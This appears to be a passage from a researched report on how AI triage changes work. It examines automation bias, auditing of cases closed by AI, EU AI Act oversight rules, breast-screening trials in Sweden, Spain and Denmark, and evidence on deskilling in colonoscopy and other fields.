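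On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time without AI, 50 percent when they saw its wrong predictions, and 55 percent when it deferred. Deferral seems to have undone some of the harm. But when the AI deferred, clinicians failed to treat 42 percent of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31 percent without AI. They gave unnecessary treatment about as often as without AI, and rated the cases as slightly harder.

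The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that there was nothing to treat. Or the predictions they could still see, such as those for pneumonia, may have drawn their attention away from heart failure. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group had predictions withheld without a deferral message. Missed treatment increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. The effect may therefore fade with experience, though the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

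Workers could instead decide which cases to hand to the AI. In an earlier experiment by Gupta and co-authors (2019), people and AI together beat the AI alone only when the AI chose which cases to delegate. People tried to delegate sensibly but couldn't tell which cases they were likely to get wrong.

### When the AI gives a wrong answer

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect any case that comes with an AI's opinion. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

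Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion, so some of this gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the AI was simulated, so the figures don't carry over directly to real products.

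In a 2026 experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, ten readers assessed 60 mammography cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. With the AI, their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent on cancers that it had missed. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at these scans slightly less intently.

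On healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, however, readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it, raising specificity from 21 to 39 percent. In one example, the AI's marks carried suspicion scores of 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured readers. The main danger in this experiment was therefore a missing mark, which readers seem to have taken as a sign that nothing was wrong. Some clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues may have interpreted a deferral the same way.

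Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this overreliance from a milder effect, in which readers shift towards the AI's threshold for flagging a scan. That threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. In the test where half the scans showed cancer, readers using the AI missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, but they also flagged far fewer healthy scans. A hospital that uses AI to remove normal scans and then advise on the rest should therefore check that the advice suits a set with a higher share of cancers. Otherwise the advice may cancel out some of the sensitivity readers gain when cancers are more common.

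Other studies find weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, clear automation bias occurred in about 7 percent of cases, and AI improved the pathologists' performance overall. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though there were too few instances to be sure. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and stronger when paid online participants judged things they had no stake in.

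The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work. This may be a problem at companies that pay workers per case, as Alibaba did.

### Finding errors in closed cases

In all these experiments, people look at every case they are responsible for. When AI closes a case alone, it can't mislead a reviewer, but no one is there to notice its mistakes. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of systems that report normal chest X-rays, found that the systems closed 42.3 percent of X-rays on average and caught 97.8 percent of the abnormal ones. If 6,000 of 100,000 X-rays are abnormal, such a system would wrongly close 132 of them, or about 0.3 percent of the 42,300 it closes.

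Suppose the chatbot at the invented call centre has the same error rate. It closes 60,000 calls a month and gets 0.3 percent of them wrong in ways that customers don't notice, such as quoting the wrong deadline for disputing a payment. That makes 180 hidden errors a month. A manager has staff check a random sample, spending two minutes on each call.

| Calls checked | Staff time | Errors found on average | Chance of finding none |
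|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 hours | 0.9 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 3 | 5% |
| 6,000 | 200 hours | 18 | Practically zero |

The chance of finding no errors in a sample of *n* calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the error rate. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one error requires a sample of about 3 / *p*, which is 1,000 calls here. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate is probably no higher than about 1 percent, but there could still be nearly 600 errors a month. The German mammography study found about one cancer per 7,700 scans tagged normal. At that rate, an auditor would need to reread about 23,000 scans for the same 95 percent chance of finding one.

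Even the sample of 1,000 only helps estimate the error rate, since about 177 of the 180 errors stay undetected. A change in that rate would also take time to detect. If it doubled, the average number of errors found each month would rise from three to six, but even at the original rate, six or more would turn up by chance in about one month a year.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error she sees. But almost everything she checks is correct, and people miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect). If she missed 30 percent of them, as radiologists did in ordinary work in Evans and colleagues' study, she would need about 1,425 calls instead of 1,000. Planting known errors would show how many she misses. Evans and colleagues recommend something similar for screening, and none of their radiologists reported noticing a planted scan during ordinary work. They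 also mention laboratory evidence that a short burst of cases with many targets can change how people search afterwards, so auditors might benefit from a warm-up. Proposals to return some normal scans to radiologists' lists would also provide a sample to audit.

A manager can save time by checking the calls where the chatbot was least confident. If half of the 180 errors were among the 6,000 calls closest to the threshold, 200 checks there would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But these checks would miss calls where the chatbot was confident and wrong, so the manager still has to check some calls at random.

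### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that make a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override the output or stop the system.

The power to override is useful only for cases that somebody looks at. The duty to watch for anomalies could also cover closed cases, but the article sets no sample size or maximum rate of undetected errors. A supervisor given a stop button and 300 closed cases a month to check would still have a 41 percent chance of seeing none of the 180 errors. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had confirmed that they understood what a deferral meant and still left more patients untreated.

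Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The original date for many high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it, the National Law Review reports. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Software that reads scans would generally fall under the later date. An ordinary customer-service chatbot probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the company that runs it will mostly decide how many of its closed calls to check.

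## Trials of AI triage in clinical work

Breast-screening programmes in Sweden, Spain and Denmark have tried AI triage on women who came for ordinary screening, where a radiologist's false alarm leads to more tests for the woman. All three used Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical that scores each scan for the risk of cancer. One radiologist still read the low-risk scans in Sweden and Denmark, but nobody read them in Spain.

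### Sweden, Spain and Denmark

Before AI, two radiologists read every scan in all three programmes. A recall means calling a woman back for more tests, and a recall that finds no cancer is a false positive. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these cancers grew after the scan, and the readers missed others that were already there.

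Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to screening by the usual two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the AI group, scans with the highest score, 10, went to two radiologists and all others went to one. Readers could see the score from the start, and at the end of each reading they turned on marks showing where the AI had found something suspicious.

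This changed the mix of readings only slightly. Of every 100 scans, about seven scored 10 and got two readings, and the rest got one. High-risk scans therefore made up 14 of the 107 readings, or 13 percent, compared with 7 percent when every scan gets two readings.

MASAI's designers used the prevalence effect on purpose. Citing Evans and colleagues' mammography study, they hoped the scores would create a "beneficial bias", making readers less inclined to flag low-risk scans and more inclined to flag high-risk ones. The final results are consistent with this aim. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports sensitivity of 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, with specificity of 98.5 percent in both groups. But readers also had the AI's marks, so the trial can't show how much of the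 improvement came from the scores.

The readers were told to recall any woman whose scan the software rated in roughly the riskiest 1 percent, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They used their own judgment and recalled 38.9 percent of these women.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the Córdoba trial, published in Nature Medicine in March 2026, which compared two procedures on the same scans from 31,301 women. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the AI procedure, the software marked 19,917 scans with scores of 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the other 11,384.

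Radiologists in the standard procedure also read every closed scan, and they found 11 cancers, or about one in 1,800 scans. Nine were in tomosynthesis scans, which image the breast in layers. In a programme that used only the AI procedure, nobody would have read those 11 scans. Even so, the AI procedure found more cancers overall. It caught 54 that the standard procedure missed, and missed 24 that the standard procedure caught.

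*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) compared 60,751 women screened in the Copenhagen area of Denmark before AI was introduced in November 2021 with 58,246 screened afterwards, so it had no concurrent control group. One senior radiologist read the scans that the AI scored as probably normal, and two read the rest with AI support. "Probably normal" meant a score of 5 or below at first, and 7 or below from May 2022.

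| | MASAI, Sweden | Córdoba, Spain | Capital Region, Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Randomly assigned women | The same scans, read both ways | Women screened before AI |
| Who reads low-risk scans | One radiologist | Nobody | One radiologist |
| Fewer readings with AI | 44.2% | 63.6% | 33.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 without AI, 6.4 with | 6.3 without AI, 7.3 with | 7.0 before AI, 8.2 after |
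| Women recalled | 1.9% without AI, 2.1% with (could be chance) | 4.8% without AI, 5.5% with | 3.1% before AI, 2.5% after |
| False positives | 1.4% without AI, 1.5% with (could be chance) | 4.2% without AI, 4.8% with | 2.4% before AI, 1.6% after |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 without AI, 1.55 with (could be chance) | The design can't show this | No figures as of February 2026 |

Only MASAI has figures for interval cancers, which are the best check on whether screening missed something important. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The difference may be due to chance, but the data make an increase of more than about 18 percent unlikely, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept any increase below 20 percent. In Córdoba every woman had both procedures, so researchers can't attribute an interval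 cancer to either one.

### Why recalls rose in Córdoba and fell in Denmark

In both programmes, the scans left for radiologists were more likely to show cancer. In Córdoba, the share of scans radiologists read that had a known cancer rose from 0.8 to 2.1 percent. In Denmark, the riskier third of scans grew to half of all readings. If people flag more scans when cancer is more common, recalls should have risen in both programmes.

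In Córdoba, the standard procedure led to about 1,500 recalls. The AI procedure led to about 1,720, all from the 11,384 scans that people still read. If all 1,500 recalls under the standard procedure had come from those same scans, the recall rate on them would have risen from 13 to 15 percent. But some came from scans the AI had closed, including those of the 11 women with cancer, so readers' recall rate on the remaining scans rose by more than that.

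Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the recall rate passed the trial's non-inferiority test, but OncoDaily reports that it failed. The numbers support OncoDaily, because the trial allowed a relative rise of 5 percent and recalls rose by 14.8 percent. However, the extra recalls did not lower the share of recalled women who had cancer, which was about 13 percent under either procedure.

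A richer list is probably not the main reason for the rise in recalls. The AI took 62.1 percent of readings of ordinary mammograms and 65.5 percent of readings of tomosynthesis scans, so both lists became richer to a similar degree. Yet the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points for ordinary mammograms and hardly changed for tomosynthesis. The AI's marks may have influenced readers more when they had only a flat image to check the marks against, though the trial didn't test this.

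Córdoba's rules may also have contributed. The programme recalls a woman if either reader wants to, with no further discussion, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study there. It has no consensus step like those in Sweden and Denmark, where radiologists can settle doubtful cases or disagreements. If AI support makes each reader slightly more likely to flag a scan, a consensus step can remove some of the extra flags.

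Much of the fall in the Danish recall rate may be a return to normal, because the rate was unusually high in the period that Lauritzen and colleagues used as their baseline. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026), a talk to Danish doctors by Ilse Vejborg, who heads the programme, gives the longer history. The rate was 2.5 percent in the round that ended in September 2020, 3.09 percent in the year or so before AI, and 2.46 percent with AI.

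The programme was also running late, so the typical woman in the AI group had gone 993 days since her last screening, compared with 845 days in the earlier group. Tumours had five more months to grow, which would raise the number of cancers found with or without AI. Vejborg compared women with similar gaps between screenings, and in the one group where the difference was clear, detection rose from 0.64 to 0.96 percent. The delay is therefore unlikely to account for all of the increase.

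Some of the fall in recalls could still be real. After the programme raised the cutoff in May 2022 and sent more scans to a single reader, the recall rate dropped from 2.72 to 2.29 percent. A healthy woman whose scan goes to one reader has one chance of a false alarm instead of two. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* finds that triage reduced recalls by 11 percent on average, with wide variation between studies.

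Having one radiologist read each low-risk scan was also worthwhile. Danish radiologists recalled only 0.4 percent of the women with these scans, 215 in all, and 14 of them had cancer. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the previous scan, which the radiologists had for comparison and the AI didn't.

The three programmes provide little evidence that readers recall far too many healthy women when a higher proportion of the women on their list have cancer. MASAI is the best evidence because it was randomised, and it had seven more false positives among 53,043 women. But it raised that proportion the least. Córdoba raised it much more, and the evidence there is mixed.

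### How many scans a programme can safely remove

A screening programme can tolerate the AI missing a few cancers if radiologists catch more when cancer is more common among the mammograms they read. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines this trade-off using 114,229 old American mammograms. When the AI removed 36 percent of them, it removed 30 cancers that radiologists had originally caught. The remaining mammograms contained 129 cancers that radiologists had originally missed. If the higher share of cancers helped radiologists find 30 percent of those, they would detect 39 more cancers and lose the 30 that the AI removed.

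When the AI removed 75 percent of scans, those scans included 141 cancers that radiologists had caught. The remaining scans contained only 66 cancers that radiologists had missed. If radiologists now found 30 percent of those 66, they would detect 20 more cancers but miss the 141 in the removed scans.

The 30 percent figure is invented. The paper tries values from 10 to 70 percent and calls for a study in which radiologists read the same cases with different amounts removed. For the German programme, Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the scans that the AI tagged normal. They found that recalls would have been 15 percent lower than without AI, and that nearly all of the gain in cancer detection would have remained. Their calculation makes a simpler assumption, that the radiologists would have made the same decisions on the other scans if they had not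 also been reading those tagged normal.

The Córdoba trial is the closest to a live test. Its AI procedure gained 54 cancer detections and lost 24. The readers had the AI's marks as well as a list with a higher proportion of cancers, so the 54 can't replace the hypothetical 30 percent.

### Readings, minutes and recalls

In all three programmes, "workload" means the number of readings. That number can fall by more than reading time does, because the AI removes the scans that are quick to read.

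In the German data, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans that the AI had tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. The normal ones made up 59 percent of scans but only 46 percent of reading time. Without them, the average reading would take a third longer. If the same times held in Córdoba, cutting readings by 63.6 percent would save about half of the reading time. Part of the difference in time per scan could come from the tag itself, since radiologists may spend less time on a scan when they see it tagged normal.

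Reading scans is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres and reading times from 15 of them. Reading every scan twice took up 9 percent of the radiologists' working time, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 4.5 percent, or about 3.3 full-time jobs nationwide.

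A small rise in recalls could cancel the time saved on readings. Hovda and colleagues assume that a reading takes one minute and examining a recalled woman takes an hour, so one extra recall for every 60 women screened would cancel the whole saving. If the recall rate rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, radiologists would have more work than before.

Vejborg's estimate is a little lower, at 30 to 50 readings per recall. At that rate, the 220 or so extra recalls in Córdoba are equivalent to 6,600 to 11,000 readings, out of nearly 40,000 saved. The net saving is still large, but it is less than 63.6 percent. In Denmark, where recalls fell, counting them increases the saving, if AI caused the fall.

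Some of the reading work that AI saves can also return as other work. MASAI's AI group had 65 more consensus meetings than the control group, a trivial increase. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that in British studies, AI sent more scans to arbitration, where further readers settle disagreements, but total workload still fell.

The Norwegian figures also show that triage can change only part of a radiologist's day. Norwegian breast radiologists spend most of their time on work other than screening, whereas a bank agent whose chatbot takes the password calls may spend all her time on the calls that remain. How radiologists use the time they save could matter more than how much they save. Lauritzen said in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* that AI frees radiologists for high-risk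 scans and for women who need follow-up. Those are the harder parts of the job, so their week could become more demanding even if their hours stayed the same.

### Fatigue and burnout

None of the published results from the three programmes includes a measure of fatigue or burnout. Comparing burnout between MASAI's two groups would have been impossible, because the same 16 radiologists read scans for both. They rolled a die before each session to determine which group's scans they would read.

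The trial used a die to randomly assign whole sessions to AI-supported or ordinary reading, so asking people one question about tiredness at the end of each session would have shown which kind of reading tired them more.

For *Radiologist burnout*, Parikh and Lexa (2026) looked for studies that measured burnout directly. They discuss two, both from China, with opposite results. In a national survey of 6,726 radiologists, 40.9 percent of those who used AI were burned out, compared with 38.6 percent of those who didn't, and more use was associated with more burnout. This association was stronger among radiologists with heavy workloads and those who disliked AI. In the other survey, of radiologists at 68 public hospitals, those who had used AI for longer were less burned out.

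The 2.3-point gap is small, and it may arise because hospitals with overworked radiologists are the keenest to buy AI. In the other survey, radiologists who couldn't stand the software may have left, leaving the contented ones as long-term users. As Parikh and Lexa describe them, both surveys asked about the use of AI in general, so a radiologist whose software draws boxes on every scan would count the same as one whose software had taken the normal scans away. Parikh and Lexa conclude that the effect of AI on burnout is unknown. The evidence on triage in particular may be even weaker.

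They do describe several ways in which triage could make the work worse. Many American radiologists are paid by a measure of output that doesn't account for the complexity of each case. A radiologist left with only post-operative brain tumours would read fewer scans and could earn less for a harder day. Alibaba's workers were in a similar position, as they lost money on every slow chat.

Another worry is that radiologists will be blamed for overruling the AI. Parikh and Lexa cite evidence that people see a radiologist as more at fault for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Some radiologists now write a note in the report explaining why they disagree with the software, which slows them down. MASAI's readers dismissed more than 60 percent of the scans that the AI considered riskiest. They were usually right, but a lawyer could later cite any of these dismissals in court.

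### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Letting AI close normal chest X-rays without a radiologist would take automation as far as it went in Córdoba, but with a much more varied group of patients. The argument for doing so in Britain is the reporting backlog. Nash and colleagues put the shortage of radiologists at 30 percent and estimate that 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report.

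As of April 2026, British law didn't allow AI to report X-rays on its own, because the rules on medical radiation required a human operator to sign off every report. Data protection law also lets people refuse a purely automated decision that seriously affects them, so a hospital would need a way for patients to opt out. In the European Union, a product from the company Oxipit is already approved to report normal X-rays on its own.

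The legal definition of a report also involves more than the image. A normal X-ray of a lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight may still call for a CT scan, and software that analyses only the image can't detect that need. There is also no agreed definition of "normal". An old man with chronic lung disease may have an X-ray that is normal for him but would be alarming in a student. A strict definition leaves most X-rays with radiologists and a loose one removes many more, so two hospitals with the same software could leave their radiologists very different lists of X-rays to read.

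Nash and colleagues fear that radiologists will be left with a disproportionate number of complex or subtle cases, leading to fatigue and errors. They also worry that radiologists' sense of what is normal will shift. They give no measurements of either problem.

The worry about a shift in case mix looks premature, because an AI set cautiously enough to report alone identifies only 28 to 67 percent of normal X-rays. If half of a hospital's X-rays are normal, normal ones still make up between 25 and 42 percent of what radiologists read after the AI removes those it identifies. The effect is smaller still in breast screening, because about 98 percent of the scans left for radiologists in Córdoba showed no cancer.

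The normal scans that remain are the odd-looking ones, though, and a radiologist may need plain ones for comparison. On a cautious setting, the AI also passes on many healthy X-rays as possibly abnormal, which Nash and colleagues warn could sway the radiologist and lead to needless tests. Seeing many normal X-rays does less to keep her judgment calibrated if the software has marked them all as suspect.

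### Mixed lists and breaks

Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists more frequent breaks, keeping a mixture of cases on their lists, or sending a random selection of normal X-rays back to them. They cite no trial of any of these proposals.

MASAI and the Danish programme give some indirect evidence on mixed lists. Both used AI to drop the second reading of low-risk scans but kept the first, so every radiologist continued to see ordinary mammograms. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. This suggests that a mixed list does no harm, but neither programme compared it with a list of only risky scans, and the radiologists were not asked which they would find less tiring.

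If Córdoba sent a random tenth of its closed scans back to one radiologist each, that would add only about 2,000 readings, and the reduction in readings would fall from 63.6 to 60.4 percent. The sample would also serve as a weak audit, since on average it would contain one of the 11 cancers. It is unclear whether seeing 2,000 plainly normal scans among 13,000 would do anything for a radiologist's judgement. If the software labels them as low-risk, she may glance at each for a few seconds and learn nothing.

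MASAI's method would suit a proper test. Before each session, radiologists could be randomly assigned to read only high-risk scans, the same scans mixed with normal ones, or the same scans with breaks in place of the normal ones. Researchers could plant scans with known cancers to measure changes in accuracy, and use a short questionnaire to measure tiredness.

### Family doctors and the simpler patients

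General practice has tried similar divisions of work without modern AI by having nurses or other staff deal with some patients first. *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell et al., 2014) reports a trial with about 21,000 patients in 42 English practices. When a patient asked for a same-day appointment, some practices had a doctor phone first, some had a nurse phone using decision-support software, and the rest carried on as usual.

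Over the next four weeks, patients had 33 percent more contacts with the practice if a doctor had phoned and 48 percent more if a nurse had. Many of them still needed an appointment, so the phone call was an extra contact. Counting contacts has the same weakness as counting readings, since a phone call can be much shorter than a visit, and the overall cost of care was about the same.

A Dutch trial looked more directly at the work left for doctors. In *Impact of nurse practitioners on workload of general practitioners* (2004), Laurant and colleagues had nurses take on part of the care of patients with conditions such as asthma. The doctors' workload didn't fall. If anything, they saw slightly more patients during surgery hours, and their own ratings of their workload didn't clearly change. The nurses had mostly provided care that patients weren't getting before.

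Both trials are old, and a nurse phoning a patient is different from software closing a case. But they are a warning against estimating doctors' remaining work by subtracting the cases AI handles, which assumes that the total number of cases stays the same. Patients who can get an answer the same day may well ask more questions, and some of those will reach the doctor.

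## Before-and-after studies of skill and training

None of the breast-screening trials tracked whether radiologists' own ability changed as they got used to AI. Experienced workers may get worse at the cases AI takes, or better at the hard ones they now see more often. Beginners may lose the easy cases they would have learned on. Most before-and-after research is about whether experienced workers get worse, and most of it comes from colonoscopy, where AI helps doctors with cases but doesn't take any away.

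### Polish doctors before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. A common measure of skill is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking anything on the screen that looks like a polyp.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. In the three months before AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in 648 colonoscopies without AI and 25.3 percent in 734 with it, so even with AI the doctors did no better than before. Fortune (2025) reports that the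 result surprised Romańczyk.

The patients had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the later unaided group were about three years younger, which lowers the chance of adenomas, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in over a third of cases, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

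It is unclear whether the doctors were busier, since they did more of these colonoscopies but screening colonoscopies had stopped. The study also has no data on how long they spent looking, which would show whether they hurried.

The fall was very uneven. Detection fell by eight and twelve percentage points at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and by only one and four points at the others. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average anyway. The rate for the five women in the study fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The decline among the 14 men was small enough to be due to chance.

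The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. Margondai and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas are usually bigger and easier to see than other adenomas, and there were so few that the study could have missed a drop of nearly half.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably still knew how to find adenomas. They averaged 28 years' experience, and a few months of partial help seems too short to undo that. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made them less focused and motivated when it was off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, suggest that doctors who use AI may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. That would do no harm while the AI was on.

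The study is weak evidence of how losing password calls affects a bank agent. The Polish doctors kept doing whole colonoscopies, and did 47 percent of them without AI. The agent gets no practice on those calls, but she also doesn't get used to waiting for software to point things out.

### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

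| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors, either during its use or afterwards. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with it, but their apparent lasting gain almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced group, a fall to about 23 percent is within the margin of error, so a modest loss is possible, but one as steep as in Poland is unlikely.

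Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, think timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors might therefore become less watchful during periods when they use AI, and recover once they stop.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), a three-year study of 4,712 colonoscopies at a Japanese hospital, makes that explanation less convincing. Half the hospital's rooms had AI, and doctors there also switched between working with and without it, but their unaided detection didn't decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before the hospital introduced AI improved further.

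This study has problems too. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. The rate of invasive cancer was 1.8 percent in the patients examined without AI and 0.7 percent in the others, so the two groups may not have been comparable. Okumura and colleagues say in *Reply to Henry and East* that this probably reflects differences they didn't measure, and recommend caution. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the software.

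The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy comes from one short study, by Budzyń and colleagues, and two larger studies didn't find the effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of such a decline in clinical medicine. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating.

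### Pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots are a better example of disuse, because an autopilot flies the plane for most of a trip. In 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing failed instruments.

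Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice was a better predictor of their performance than total experience. This result is less reassuring, since a long career didn't make up for a lack of recent flying. But both studies tested pilots who already flew automated aircraft, so neither could measure how much skill those pilots had lost.

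A bank agent who hasn't reset a password for a year would probably relearn the steps in minutes. If pilots are a guide, she would have more trouble noticing that a caller whose request sounds routine is trying to break into someone else's account.

### Staff who felt their skills slipping

Some workers say they can feel their skills declining. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the first year of an AI that drafts radiation plans for cancer patients at a North American hospital system. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists and administrators. Planning became 15 percent faster and the plans improved, but after a few months some staff began to worry. One experienced specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted approving plans too quickly.

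The study used interviews, workshops and sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked, so it can't show how much skill anyone lost. A specialist who approves too quickly may also lack care rather than ability, and she could learn to be more careful much faster than she could rebuild a lost skill.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Such fears are sometimes misplaced. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of those complications.

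This is a fair point about skills that technology makes obsolete, but it is less reassuring about the skill of checking the technology, which people need as long as the technology makes mistakes.

### Getting better at hard cases

No published study appears to have followed workers' skill on hard cases after automation took the easy ones. Agents who handle disputed payments all day should get better at them, and research on specialisation offers some clues about whether they do.

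In 2003, John Birkmeyer and colleagues found that American patients were less likely to die after a difficult operation if their surgeon performed it more often. Practice probably helps, though good surgeons may also attract more patients. In 2009, Sriram Narayanan and colleagues found that the most productive software maintenance workers combined specialisation with some variety. These studies suggest that more hard cases would help a human agent, up to a point, though neither involved AI.

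How much a worker learns also depends on whether she finds out how the case ended. A surgeon usually knows whether the patient recovered, but an agent who sends a disputed payment to another department may never hear how it was resolved, so she could handle a hundred such calls and learn little. She may also learn the wrong lesson. Alibaba's workers, for example, may have concluded from dealing with angry customers that effort was pointless.

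Agents' improvement would be hard to measure because the AI improves too. Each time it takes over the easiest of an agent's remaining calls, her success rate could fall even as her skill rises. A bank could avoid this problem by tracking a kind of call that the chatbot never takes, such as calls about the accounts of customers who have died. If agents settled these calls faster after the bank introduced the chatbot, and fewer callers had to ring again, that would be some evidence that the agents had learned from the extra practice.

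### How beginners use easy cases

Easy cases often prepare workers for harder ones. A new bank agent who resets passwords for a month learns the software, the identity checks and how to end a call politely, and most of her mistakes are easy to fix. She also hears enough ordinary calls to start noticing odd ones. Her supervisor can then add harder calls one type at a time. If a chatbot takes the easy calls, she has to learn all of this on hard calls, such as those from grieving customers.

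In radiology, reading the easy cases is part of the skill. Nash and colleagues point out that some consider it harder to call an image normal with confidence than to spot disease. A trainee who mostly sees abnormal scans gets little practice at identifying normal ones.

A skill that was never learned is also harder to detect and repair than one that was lost. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, notes that deskilling shows up as a drop from earlier test results, and that the obvious remedy is to bring back the practice. A beginner has no earlier results for comparison. The medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran argued in The Guardian that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may relearn it, but one who never learned may not be able to, according to a summary in 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Trainees used to struggle to list possible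 diagnoses and learn from the ones they missed, but now a chatbot can give them a nearly perfect list.

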